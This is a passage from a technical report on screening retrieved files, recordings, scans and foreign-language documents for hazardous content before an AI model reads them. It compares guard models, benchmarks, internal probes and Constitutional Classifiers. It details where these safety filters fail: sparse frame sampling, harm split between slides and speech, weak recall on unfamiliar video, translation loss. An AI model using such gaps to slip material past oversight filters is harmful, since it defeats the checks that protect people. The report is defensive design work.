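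### Closing the gaps

A developer can start with a file-type inventory that records each retrieved file's actual type and size, whether the model opened it, and how much of it the filter read. The inventory should measure the amount of data as well as the number of files. In Wei and colleagues' archive, a filter limited to PDFs, Word documents and slides could read more than half the files but less than 3% of the text and table data.

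For tables, the filter can copy the header to the top of every chunk. In the 6,000-row example, that adds 20 tokens to each 1,200-token chunk, or less than 2%, whereas repeating the labels in every row could double the length. Checking a very large table in full may still take too much compute. The survey *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* (2025) describes methods that select the rows or columns with the key information. A filter could check the header and a sample of rows this way, but it might miss a few unusual rows.

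The filter should also judge an attachment together with its parent paper, which may explain a spreadsheet's codes and reveal its subject. *Ten simple rules for making the supplement increase your paper’s impact* advises authors to define abbreviations and variables in the supplement, which would help filters as well as readers. But the filter shouldn't decide based on the paper's subject alone. A paper on a dangerous disease may have a supplement that lists only the ages of hospital patients, and blocking that supplement wouldn't improve safety.

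Some formats will remain unreadable to the filter. A developer could hold these files back from the model until suitable software or a human reviewer has checked them. If that rule covered everything in Wei and colleagues' archive except text-bearing files, it would hold back about 26% of supplementary files, or 20% if the filter could unpack compressed files and read their contents. Limiting the rule to papers that a topic classifier has flagged would hold back far fewer. If the classifier flagged 2% of papers and these had the usual mix of attachments, the rule would hold back about 0.4% of supplementary files.

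## Omni-UBench: audio, video and mixed media

Models such as Gemini and Qwen3-Omni can take audio and video directly. A product that passes recordings to such a model needs a filter that can check them too. The filter can transcribe the speech, check still frames, or use an omni-modal guard, a single guard model that accepts text, images, audio and video.

### Three channels in a recorded lecture

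Suppose a food-science department posts a 50-minute lecture on sponge cake. The lecturer talks, shows slides and makes a cake.

| Channel | In the lecture | What a transcript keeps | What a few still frames keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | "Use equal weights of these three, then fold it in like this" | The words, with some errors | Nothing |
| Slides | Ingredients, weights and oven temperature | Only what the lecturer reads aloud | Whichever slides are on screen, if the text is legible |
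| Demonstration | Slow turns of a spoon through the batter | "Like this" | A spoon in a bowl |

A filter that reads the transcript would probably identify the topic, because the lecturer is likely to say "cake" and "eggs" often. It would have more trouble determining whether the recording contains a usable recipe, because the quantities are on the slides and the lecturer demonstrates the technique by hand. A transcript also omits background sounds and can garble overlapping speech.

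Developers can check a video's visual content by running an image guard on sampled frames. Zhu and colleagues used this method to test guards that don't accept video when they evaluated their own guard, GuardReasoner-Omni. They took 16 evenly spaced frames from each video and flagged the video if the guard flagged any frame. Llama Guard 4 averaged an F1 of only 24.6 across five sets of videos. In a 50-minute lecture, 16 frames is about one every three minutes, so a slide shown for one minute could easily fall between two samples.

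A guard that sampled more frames would catch more slides, but it still couldn't follow a sequence if it judged each frame separately. Folding and beating look much the same in a still picture, and separate judgments ignore the order of the steps. A step-by-step demonstration may therefore contain no single frame that looks harmful.

### Errors in transcripts

Speech recognition works well on clear, everyday speech, but its errors tend to fall on technical terms, which are often the words a hazard filter most needs to catch. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses recent recordings from video sites, transcribed by people. One part covers 12 fields, including medicine and engineering, in English and Chinese, and measures errors only on specialist terms and names. With the most accurate system for each field, the error rate averaged about 12% in English and 11% in Chinese, and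 ranged from 2% to 23% across individual fields.

Another part covers 14 languages and regional varieties, many of which are scarce in older tests. Eight of them also appear in FLEURS, an older benchmark of sentences read aloud. For those eight, the error rate of the best system for each averaged 4.5% on FLEURS and 19.6% on the new recordings. Across all 14, the lowest error rates ranged from about 10% to 51%. But Tu and colleagues favoured spontaneous conversation, often with background noise, and a lecturer with a good microphone may be easier to transcribe.

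Numbers are another weak point for speech recognition. *AfriVox-v2* (2026), which tests it in African languages, reports error rates of 20.3% for numbers and 23.1% for names, even with the strongest models. If "sugar" is misheard once, a filter can still catch it when the word comes up again, but a quantity may come up only once.

A word list can help speech-recognition models transcribe specialist terms. *Stan* (2026) describes an assistant for a thermodynamics course, built on transcripts of the lectures. The speech-recognition model Whisper often transcribed specialist terms incorrectly, but did much better once it had a list of them. The instructor knew which terms would come up, whereas a retrieval filter would have to infer them from the slides or the page that hosts the video.

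*Do Slides Help?* (2025) studies slides as context for transcribing conference talks. It counts technical terms missing from a transcript separately from those wrongly inserted. Tests of a hazard filter could usefully do the same, because missing terms can cause the filter to overlook hazards and inserted ones can cause false alarms.

Correcting a transcript with a language model can make it less accurate. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), a model's first transcripts of a synthetic test set preserved 69.0% of technical terms. After the model corrected those transcripts without the audio, the share fell to 66.1%. With the audio, it was 69.3%. A model without the audio seems to replace rare words with more likely ones, as some OCR systems do.

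Models that process speech directly also misrecognize words. *S³-Bench* (2026) tests voice assistants on spoken science questions, and its best offline model had a keyword error rate of over 36%. *MUSCAT* (2026) found similar difficulties in recorded discussions of scientific papers. The model that answers the user may therefore miss the same word as the filter, but if it also receives the video, it may be able to read that word on a slide.

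### GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard

An omni-modal guard can avoid the transcript altogether. GuardReasoner-Omni first appeared in February 2026 as a guard for text, images and video, and a later revision added audio. The revised version uses 181,000 training samples and starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, a fairly small general model that accepts all four media. Training has two stages:

1. The guard learns from written explanations. One model explains why each sample is harmful or harmless, another checks the explanation for gaps and faulty logic, and the first then fixes the problems. GuardReasoner-Omni learns to write an explanation of this kind before it gives its verdict.
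2. The guard practises on hard cases. The team runs each training sample through the guard eight times and keeps the samples that it gets right only some of the time. The guard then earns rewards for correct verdicts, with a preference for short explanations.

For the larger version, with 7 billion parameters, the second stage raised the average F1 on requests from 85.4 to 86.4. It also cut the guard's average output from 280 tokens to 177, which helps a filter keep up with live traffic.

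In *OMNIGUARD*, a separate team (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had already built a similar guard by training the same base model on more than 210,000 samples, also with explanations from larger models. The table gives the F1 scores that each team's results imply for its 7-billion-parameter guard. The teams used different tests, so the columns aren't directly comparable.

| Medium | GuardReasoner-Omni | OmniGuard |
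|---|---|---|
| Text | 82 | 77 |
| Images | 92 | 75 |
| Audio | 86 | 66 |
| Video | 81 | 81 |

On these figures, video looks no harder than text. The OmniGuard team also retrained the guard with each medium left out in turn. Its F1 on video fell from 78.9 to 76.6 when video was left out, which suggests that most of what it learned from the other media carried over to video.

A lecture would still be hard for either guard to check. To save computing power, GuardReasoner-Omni sampled its training videos at one frame per second, up to 128 frames per video. Spread evenly over a 50-minute lecture, 128 frames would be one every 23 seconds. Each frame had at most about 50,000 pixels, or roughly 300 by 170 for a widescreen picture. A line of text a thirtieth of a slide's height would be less than six pixels tall. An operator could give the guard sharper frames, but it wasn't trained on video that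 sharp.

### What Omni-UBench measures

These guards do worse in outside tests. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 183,977 samples drawn from 37 existing collections. About 22% are harmless, and more than half are jailbreaks. Several language models relabelled the samples whose original labels were missing or inconsistent, and people corrected the ones on which the models disagreed most.

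The team tested 15 models. Seven were general models that simply received instructions to act as a guard, and eight were trained guards, including two sizes each of GuardReasoner-Omni and OmniGuard. Each model gets three scores out of 100:

- **Safety** measures how well it detects harmful requests, both plain and disguised.
- **Utility** measures how often it passes ordinary harmless requests.
- **Reliability** measures how often it avoids false alarms on harmless inputs that have suspicious wording or no content at all.

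The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

balanced score = (safety × utility × reliability)^(1/3)

The balanced score is the geometric mean of a guard's safety, utility and reliability scores, so one very low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 80.3 for safety, 34.5 for utility and 12.2 for reliability, which gives a balanced score of 32.3, compared with an ordinary average of 42.3.

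| Model | Safety | Utility | Reliability | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5, general | 85.3 | 98.5 | 92.5 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, general | 88.6 | 93.0 | 81.5 | 87.6 |
| OmniGuard, 7 billion parameters | 67.1 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, general | 73.5 | 94.0 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, 7 billion parameters | 85.2 | 73.5 | 74.8 | 77.7 |
| MultiGuard | 83.5 | 96.3 | 26.4 | 59.7 |
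| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, general | 80.3 | 34.5 | 12.2 | 32.3 |

The two best models were not specially trained as guards, but MiMo-V2.5 has 311 billion parameters, which would make it expensive to run on every document. OmniGuard came third despite a low safety score because it rarely raised false alarms. An operator most worried about misses might reasonably prefer GuardReasoner-Omni, which ranks lower under the formula.

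Models also differ widely on particular kinds of input, which the averages don't show. For example, mean recall on deliberately encoded text was 0.41, but individual models' recall ranged from 0 to 1.

### The drop on video

Wang and colleagues also compared recall across media:

| What the guard received | Mean recall |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.86 |
| Audio | 0.90 |
| Image | 0.89 |
| Video | 0.42 |
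| Text and video | 0.76 |
| Text, video and audio | 0.93 |

The video items come from an earlier benchmark, *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which converted each of 972 short harmful requests into 24 forms, using different media and combinations of media. The audio, image and video rows therefore cover the same requests, so a difference in subject can't explain the drop.

Two of the 13 models that could take video, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard, inflate the mean recall of 0.42. They caught nearly everything, but they also flagged about half of all blank videos. Without them, mean recall falls to 0.31. GuardReasoner-Omni's smaller version caught 18% of the video items and its larger version 8%. OmniGuard's two versions caught 31% and 26%.

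These results contrast with GuardReasoner-Omni's scores on the two other video collections in Omni-UBench, where it had an F1 of at least 0.95 on SafeWatch and a recall of at least 0.97 on Video-SafetyBench. Both collections were also among the sources of its training videos. Those sources contain a lot of real footage, such as fights and crimes caught on camera, whereas the video-only items from Omni-SafetyBench consist of written words. The guard had apparently learned to recognise certain kinds of footage, which didn't prepare it for a harmful request in a different kind of video.

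The first version of GuardReasoner-Omni contained a hint of this. The larger model scored between 91.7 and 99.5 on four video tests built from its training sources, but only 67.9 on a fifth from elsewhere. A specialised video model scored 63.5 on the fifth, so that test may have been harder.

The OmniGuard experiment that left video out of training doesn't contradict this explanation. Its test videos may have shown much the same scenes as the pictures in its training data. In that case, only the medium was new to the guard.

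Omni-UBench gives some evidence that skills can transfer to less familiar videos. The team trained its own guards on text, images and audio, and recall on the video items rose from 0.13 to 0.46 for one model and from 0.15 to 0.51 for another. However, the training text included 200 items from Omni-SafetyBench, which may have made that benchmark's videos easier to recognise.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't make GuardReasoner-Omni a usable video filter, because it already flags too many harmless videos. On a set of harmless videos with ordinary questions, the smaller version flagged 59% and the larger one 47%. Used as a filter, it could block about half of harmless videos, such as cookery videos, and still miss most hazardous recordings of a kind it hadn't trained on.

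### Channels that complete each other

Mean recall was highest when the guards received text, video and audio together. In those items every channel conveys the same harmful request, so a guard that can process only the speech can still catch it. The result may not carry over to lectures, where each channel supplies something the others lack. For example, a viewer might need both a slide that lists "200 g, 200 g, 200 g" and the lecturer's words "flour, sugar, butter" to get the recipe.

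The closest test in Omni-UBench is a set of 150 items, each pairing a harmless text with a harmless image that become harmful in combination. Mean recall was 0.39. OmniGuard, which did well on most of the harmless material, caught only 5–8% of these items. The test uses still images rather than recordings, but a guard that misses harm split between a text and an image is unlikely to do better on a 50-minute recording that combines words and pictures.

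Mixed media also weakens the model's own refusals, which might otherwise catch what the filter misses. Pan and colleagues tested 11 models and counted only the inputs that each model had understood, which they checked with a separate, harmless question. Without this check, a model that can't follow a recording could look safe. On average, the models gave harmful answers to about 16% of requests in a single medium and 37% of those that combined text, sound and pictures.

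### Blank images and silence

A guard can also flag the right item for the wrong reason. To check for this, the Omni-UBench team masked the content of samples from seven collections. They replaced each image with a blank picture of the same size, each sound clip with silence of the same length, each video with a blank clip, and the request in each text sample with a repeated placeholder word. A guard that responds to the content should flag none of these.

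Many guards flagged masked samples. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged 87% of them on average, including every silent clip, and MultiGuard flagged 77%. GuardReasoner-Omni, OmniGuard, Gemini 2.5 Flash and MiMo-V2.5 flagged almost none. The high recall of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and MultiGuard on real samples is therefore weak evidence that they understood the content. Such guards would be a poor choice for filtering lectures, which have pauses and blank screens.

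The other half of the reliability score tests whether wording alone triggers a false alarm. The team paired harmless images, recordings and videos with instructions that often accompany jailbreaks, such as a request to describe the activity in a picture. Among the models that accept each medium, the false positive rate averaged 46% for images, 29% for audio and 39% for video. People with no bad intentions often use similar wording. For example, a student who missed a lecture on sponge cake might ask a model to list the steps shown in the video, and a guard that reacts to the phrasing could block the request even though the video is harmless.

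Safety training often made this worse. The team trained several general models as guards and compared their scores before and after training. The safety score is the average for plain and disguised requests, and the reliability score is the average for suspicious wording and masked content.

| Model | Safety before | Safety after | Reliability before | Reliability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 73.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 76.2 |
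| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 47.6 | 79.8 | 95.4 | 64.7 |

MiniCPM-o-4.5 flagged no silent clips before training and 96% of them afterwards, even though it still passed 99% of ordinary harmless speech. A developer who tested it only on harmful and harmless recordings would have seen a clear improvement and missed the false alarms on silence.

The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Phi-4-Multimodal, a small model that doesn't take video, improved on both measures, although it started from a low level. The training set had only 9,426 samples, and a larger one with more harmless examples of suspicious wording might prevent some of the false alarms. OmniGuard had far more training data and very few of these false alarms, but it missed many more harmful requests than most of the other trained guards.

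### User requests and retrieved recordings

Omni-UBench sorts harmful samples into ten categories, and none is CBRN. Instructions for biological or chemical weapons appear only as an example under "physical harm", alongside self-harm and animal cruelty. A guard could score well in that category without detecting any weapons material.

The samples are also things a user might send to a model, so their labels depend on what is being requested. A sample counts as unsafe if it contains a request for harmful content or for help with a dangerous act, while purely descriptive or historical discussion counts as safe. A retrieved lecture that explains a hazardous method contains no request, so a guard that applied these rules literally could pass the whole recording. As with scientific papers, a developer would need a policy based on what the recording would help someone do, and would have to train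 and test the guard on recordings labelled under that policy.

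## Convert everything to text, or use one guard for every format

A developer whose filter has to cover scans, foreign-language papers and recorded lectures can choose among four designs. For a scanned cake recipe in Swahili, they would work like this:

- A conversion pipeline runs OCR, translates the text into English and passes it to an English classifier.
- A set of separate classifiers includes one for Swahili text or page images, and the system picks the right one.
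- An omni-modal guard takes the page image directly, as it would a video or a sound file.
- An internal classifier checks the numbers that the browsing model computes as it reads the page.

### The recall of a conversion pipeline

Each conversion can lose the hazard signal, which is whatever would let a classifier recognise the hazard. If the classifier never flags a document that has lost its signal, then:

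recall of the pipeline = share of hazardous documents that keep the signal through step 1 × share of those that keep it through step 2 × … × the classifier's recall on what remains

Suppose a company that blocks cake recipes tests its pipeline on 1,000 scanned ones in Swahili. OCR preserves enough text in 900 of them. Translation preserves enough in 90% of those, or 810, and the English classifier flags 90% of those, or 729:

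0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

The pipeline misses 27% of the recipes, although each step fails on at most 10% of what it receives. For the pipeline to catch 90%, each step would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

Multiplying the figures for OCR, translation and classification gives an exact result if the developer measures each step on the output of the one before. More often, the developer has separate figures for each step, and multiplying those assumes that the steps fail independently, which may not be true.

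The steps may all fail on the same documents, as both stages of ChatGPT agent's monitor may. If every step fails only on the same 100 faded pages, the pipeline catches 900 of the 1,000 recipes, instead of the 729 it would catch if the steps failed independently.

Errors in one step can also make the next step less accurate, which lowers recall further. A translator that preserves the signal in 90% of clean texts might do so in only 60% of texts full of OCR errors. Recall would then be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 49%.

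Finally, a conversion step may fail because the content is harmful. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study led by researchers at Meta, found that a safety-trained language model refused to translate some toxic texts. Its success rate on ordinary prose would therefore poorly predict its success on hazardous documents. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested. A pipeline could also escalate any document the model refuses to translate.

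Developers can estimate how much is lost in translation with the back-translation check that Joshi and colleagues used to clean their training data. They would translate English proxy documents into Swahili and back, then count how many the English classifier still flags. The estimated loss could be too high because it includes two translations instead of one, or too low because machine-translated Swahili may be easier to translate back than text originally written in Swahili.

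### When captions made search worse

Systems often convert pictures to text by having a vision-language model caption them. Pan, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *TSG Suggester*, tested captions in a Microsoft search system that finds the right troubleshooting guide for a cloud-computing failure. The guides contain many screenshots and diagrams that a text search can't use, so the team added captions for these images to the guides' text.

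The system was tested on 314 real incidents and 112 guides. Without captions, the correct guide was among the top five results for 81.20% of incidents. With captions, the figure fell to 58.56%.

Pan and colleagues give three reasons. Many captions were too generic, such as "a screenshot of a monitoring dashboard", which could describe much of the collection. The captions also made long guides longer, which made the numerical summaries that the search compares less distinct. And many images only repeated what the nearby text explained.

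This experiment measured search, not hazard detection, and the captions supplemented the text rather than replacing images the system could already use. A hazard classifier might handle the extra words better, but generic captions would be a problem for it too, because "a diagram of kitchen equipment" doesn't show whether the diagram contains a recipe. A developer could prompt the captioning model to list every label, quantity and arrow instead of giving a general description.

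The team's early experiments on synthetic data had been encouraging, so a developer should test captions on real documents before relying on them. Pan and colleagues did not test systems that search images directly.

### Translating first or classifying the original

*Translate, then Detect* provides the most direct comparison between classifying translated text and classifying the original. It covers 17 languages and uses only texts that people wrote and labelled. The measure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

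| Classifier for the original language | Languages in which translating first did better |
|---|---|
| Trained on a different kind of data from the test | 13 of 16 |
| Trained on the same kind of data as the test | 3 of 7 |

Translation is therefore a good choice when the alternative is an off-the-shelf classifier, but a classifier trained on matching data in the original language often does better. The comparison somewhat favours translation because it takes the best translation pipeline and the best direct classifier for each language, and there were more pipelines to choose from. When the researchers held the classifier constant, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

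Translating texts first helped more when the translation was better and more text was available in the language. That is discouraging for low-resource languages, where filters most need help. But the result also depends on the classifier, since translation improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, in six of seven low-resource languages. Llama also did the translating, so it was apparently better at translating these languages than at detecting toxicity in them.

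All of these texts came from sources such as social media, where insults and slang may have no English equivalent. Technical terms usually have one, so translation might work better on scientific papers, but a mistranslated unit or chemical name could matter more there.

### Separate classifiers and omni-modal guards

A separate classifier can be small and suited to local material. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a lightweight guard for Singapore that was 70.6% accurate on 391 test cases by native speakers, compared with 72.6% for the best commercial system tested.

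Covering twenty languages in text and speech, plus images and video, could require 42 separate classifiers, each with its own labelled data and tests. A multilingual guard reduces that number. *IndicGuard* (2026) covers 11 languages with one model, and its average F1 in the ten Indic languages is only about 0.01 below its F1 in English.

Separate classifiers also miss hazards that are spread across media, such as a lecture with quantities on the slides and ingredients in the speech. An omni-modal guard can in principle combine information from different media, but current ones often fail to, and most do poorly on unfamiliar video.

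Some guards cover less in exchange for speed. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, a model with 4 billion parameters that accepts text and images in 12 languages. It can return just a label when speed matters, or a short explanation based on the customer's own policy. They present it as a practical trade-off that adds coverage while remaining broadly competitive with specialised guards.

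### OmniGuard: using the model's own representations

*OMNIGUARD: An Efficient Approach for AI Safety Moderation Across Modalities* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) presents an internal classifier that works differently from the omni-modal guard of the same name by Zhu and colleagues.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns lists of numbers into new ones. In some layers, a sentence and its translation produce similar lists. To find the best layer, Verma and colleagues calculated a "U-Score" for each:

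U-Score = average similarity between sentences and their own translations − average similarity between sentences and translations of other sentences

The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Suppose English sentences have an average similarity of 0.8 to their Swahili translations and 0.3 to unrelated Swahili sentences. The U-Score is the difference, 0.5. If both averages were 0.8, the score would be zero, because the layer would make unrelated sentences look as similar as translations.

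In Llama 3.3 70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81. Without changing the language model, the team then trained a small neural network to label prompts as harmful or harmless from that layer's numbers, averaged over the whole prompt. They translated 2,800 English examples into other languages and used about half of the languages for training.

For images, the researchers compared pictures with captions in a second model, and for audio, they compared recordings with transcripts in a third. They used the same method three times, with a separate classifier for each medium, rather than a single guard for every format. They didn't cover video.

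The table compares its accuracy on text with that of PolyGuard, the strongest of the other guards on the six multilingual test sets.

| Test | OmniGuard (Verma) | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Six multilingual test sets | 86.4% | 83.2% |
| High-resource languages | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| Low-resource languages | 85.6% | 79.2% |

PolyGuard did better in high-resource languages, but its accuracy fell by 15 points in low-resource ones, while OmniGuard's fell by less than three. Accuracy also depended on the choice of layer. Layer 57 averaged 73.4% on four toxicity tests, compared with 59.1–68.3% for three other layers.

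Many of the other tests contained only harmful prompts, so high accuracy on them doesn't measure false alarms. PolyGuard was slightly ahead, at about 75%, on the four toxicity tests that also included harmless texts. The image classifier reached 95.4% on prompts that paired a picture with a question, but most of those test sets had no harmless examples. Its harmless training examples all came from one collection and its harmful ones from two others, so it may have partly learned to tell the collections apart.

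OmniGuard tended to be more accurate in languages where Llama was better at classifying the sentiment of texts. This is a strong argument for the design, because a filter that is weak only where the browsing model is also weak leaves a smaller coverage gap.

The classifier took 0.04 seconds in a speed test where the next fastest guard took 4.85. It is fast because the language model has already done most of the computation. But in retrieval, the model must therefore process a document before the classifier can flag it. If the document is flagged, the system would have to discard that computation and start again without the document.

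Long documents could also be a problem because the classifier averages over all the text. A 500-token hazardous passage would contribute only 0.4% of the average for a 125,000-token paper. Checking shorter sections separately should help, but Verma and colleagues tested the classifier on prompts rather than papers.

The design also requires access to the model's internal numbers. The model's developer can get them, but a company that builds a product on someone else's closed model usually can't. OpenAI and Anthropic already use classifiers of this general kind.

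### Later tests of internal classifiers

Wang and colleagues, who developed Omni-UBench, rebuilt Verma's OmniGuard on a model that also accepts video and called the result MultiGuard. MultiGuard scored 95.2 out of 100 on jailbreaks, the best of the 15 models in their main comparison, but only 71.8 on plain harmful requests. It also flagged many blank inputs as harmful, which suggests that it was often reacting to something other than harm. The fault could lie in the rebuilt version rather than the original method.

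Other studies use harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal numbers for English prompts and tested them in other languages. With these harder examples, the classifiers were less accurate in languages with fewer resources. Training on several languages, as Verma and colleagues did, might reduce this gap.

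Internal classifiers can do very well on easier tests. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 83–99% on three English benchmarks, using classifiers less than 0.2% of the size of the model they monitored. But developers should also compare such classifiers with the model's own refusals. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) found that internal monitors were no better than those refusals at the same false alarm rate. This comparison may matter less for retrieval, where the user's question may be harmless and give the model little reason to refuse.

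Each new browsing model brings extra work. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), classifiers for four families of models had almost unrelated weights, which suggests that switching families means training a new classifier. Moving a classifier to a closely related model is easier, but the old threshold may no longer suit the new model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) moved classifiers from four base models to their "distilled" versions, which had been further trained on a larger model's outputs. At the default threshold, the classifiers wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts before the move and 38–68% after it.

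### Choosing among the four designs

| | Conversion pipeline | Separate classifiers | Omni-modal guard | Internal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Reviewers can read the converted text | Results are easy to break down, but there are many classifiers to check | Some guards write explanations, which may not match the real cause | A score without a readable reason |
| Updating | Replace one step, then retest the whole pipeline | Retrain one classifier and leave the rest alone | Retrain the guard and retest every medium | Retrain or recalibrate for each browsing model |
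| Delay | Every conversion adds time | One small check | One call to a larger model | Very little, once the model has read the document |
| Shared blind spots | A topic the English classifier misses is missed in every language | Few, but hazards split between media can slip through | One gap in training can affect several media | Anything the browsing model misunderstands |
| Unsupported input | May produce fluent but wrong text | No suitable classifier exists, which is easy to detect | Usually returns a verdict anyway | Returns a score anyway |

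The last row matters most for coverage gaps, because a confident verdict on input the filter can't interpret looks like any other verdict. *SingGuard* (2026) found that several guards kept their precision high in multilingual tests by flagging too few unsafe texts. On PolyGuardPrompts, for example, Llama Guard 3 had 95.7% precision but 58.1% recall. A team that reviewed only flagged documents would find few mistakes and could conclude that the guard was working well.

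For a company that runs its own model, an internal classifier is an attractive first stage because it is fast and covers roughly what the model can understand. A conversion pipeline could then produce readable text for the second stage and any human reviewer. A company without access to the model's internals will probably need a conversion pipeline for most documents and an omni-modal guard for those that combine media.

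### Routing

A system that combines designs needs a router, which is software that decides which check each document gets. It can look at the file's actual type, the language and script of the text, and how much text each page yields. A simple set of routes might be:

| What the router finds | Where the document goes |
|---|---|
| English prose with a complete text layer | English text classifier |
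| Another language with a well-tested classifier | That classifier |
| Another language that translates well | Translation, then the English classifier |
| Figures, recordings or several media together | Omni-modal guard |
| Nothing that any check handles reliably | The default rule for unreadable content |

The recall of the whole system is the average of the routes' recalls, weighted by the share of hazardous documents that takes each route. Suppose 90% of hazardous documents go to a classifier with 90% recall, 8% go through a pipeline with 73% recall, and 2% pass unread:

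0.90 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.73 + 0.02 × 0 ≈ 0.87

Routing errors can lower this figure. A scan with an English cover sheet could go to the English classifier unless the router checks every page. When the language is unclear, the router can send the text down two routes and escalate it if either check flags it, though this causes more false alarms.

The user's request can also affect the result if the filter reads it with the document. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that judge an AI agent's next action, translating only the user's request. For the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts beyond the guards' normal variation, and translation into Amharic changed 4.4%.

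Some of the smallest guards missed more attacks, while several mid-sized ones blocked more harmless actions. The leading commercial models' results barely changed. A router could translate the request first or use a different threshold for each language, but Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested neither.

### When no filter can read the document

Some documents will not get a reliable check by any route, and the system has to pass them or withhold them. That decision depends first on whether the browsing model can use the document. If it can't, passing the document carries little risk, unless the model can run code that converts it into something readable. In that case, the filter should check the converted version.

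If the model can use the document, withholding it makes sense when:

chance that it is hazardous × cost of a miss > chance that it is harmless × cost of withholding it

If one in 10,000 unreadable documents is hazardous, withholding all of them is worthwhile only if letting a hazardous one through is at least 9,999 times as bad as withholding a harmless one. That could be true of material that helps someone cause mass deaths, but probably not of most other hazards. If the request or the surrounding text points to a dangerous subject and raises the chance that a document is hazardous to one in 100, the required ratio falls to 99.

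A single default for all unreadable content is therefore hard to justify. The operator could be stricter when the model can run code or work for hours without supervision, and more lenient when a vetted researcher is using it.

The system could give the model only the parts of a document that a filter has checked, instead of always passing or withholding the whole document. It should also record the language and format of every document that falls under the default rule, so the developer can see which kinds are most common and build a proper route for them.

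## Constitutional Classifiers: the cost of wider coverage

Every screening route a developer adds for a new language or format uses computing power and produces its own false alarms. Anthropic has published detailed figures on both for the classifiers that screen conversations with its Claude models. Those classifiers check text rather than scans or recordings, but the figures show how much careful design can reduce the computing power and false alarms that screening involves.

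### From 23.7% extra computation to about 1%

Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one language model to screen what users write and another to screen Claude's answers. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what Claude may and may not help with. Other models wrote example requests and answers for each category, and the team added paraphrases and translations.

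A prototype set to favour security over convenience refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. The next version used a smaller model, more examples of harmless content and new thresholds. It added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations.

Those figures are for a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's constitution, which covered CBRN weapons in general, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the first is an increase over Claude's usual refusal rate. Still, they suggest that covering more subjects produces more false positives even when the language and format stay the same.

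*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that refused 0.05% of requests in a month-long trial on live traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the successor's extra computation at about 1%. The table shows the steps between the old design and the new one.

| Design | Computing cost (old design = 100) | Refusals on live traffic |
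|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| An internal probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large however it is measured, but the drop in refusals is less certain. Anthropic's figure of 87% compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. In the table, the old design's rate is 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the intermediate designs also had lower refusal rates than the final one.

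### How escalation lowers the cost

Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages, as ChatGPT agent's monitor does:

average cost = cost of the first check + share escalated × cost of the second check

In the third design, the first check costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1 unit, the average is:

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

That is less than half the cost of running the second check on everything. But about 77% of the remaining cost comes from the first check, because it runs on all traffic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced it with a probe, a very simple internal classifier. In their example, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. With the first check almost free and 5.5% of traffic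 escalated, the average becomes:

0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055

This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the saving that the team reports.

A false alarm at the first stage also does little harm, because it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, so the second check cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. A developer can therefore set the first threshold low. The second check also matters for fairness, because the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

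The two checks can differ in price by much more than three to one. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) compared a small classifier with GPT-4o at sorting refusals by type, and the two agreed with human labels about equally well. It put the cost of 1,000 classifications, at 2024 prices, at about $0.005 with the small classifier and $10 with GPT-4o.

### The price of screening 1,000 documents

Most conversations are short, but a single retrieval task may fetch dozens of long files. The browsing model has to read those files anyway, so a probe on its internal activations adds almost no computation. A company without access to those activations has to pay for each conversion and each check.

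Suppose such a company retrieves 800 typed English papers, 120 typed papers in other languages, 60 English scans and 20 English recordings. Each written document has 20 pages and 15,000 tokens, and each recording lasts 50 minutes and yields about 10,000 tokens. A translation is as long as the original.

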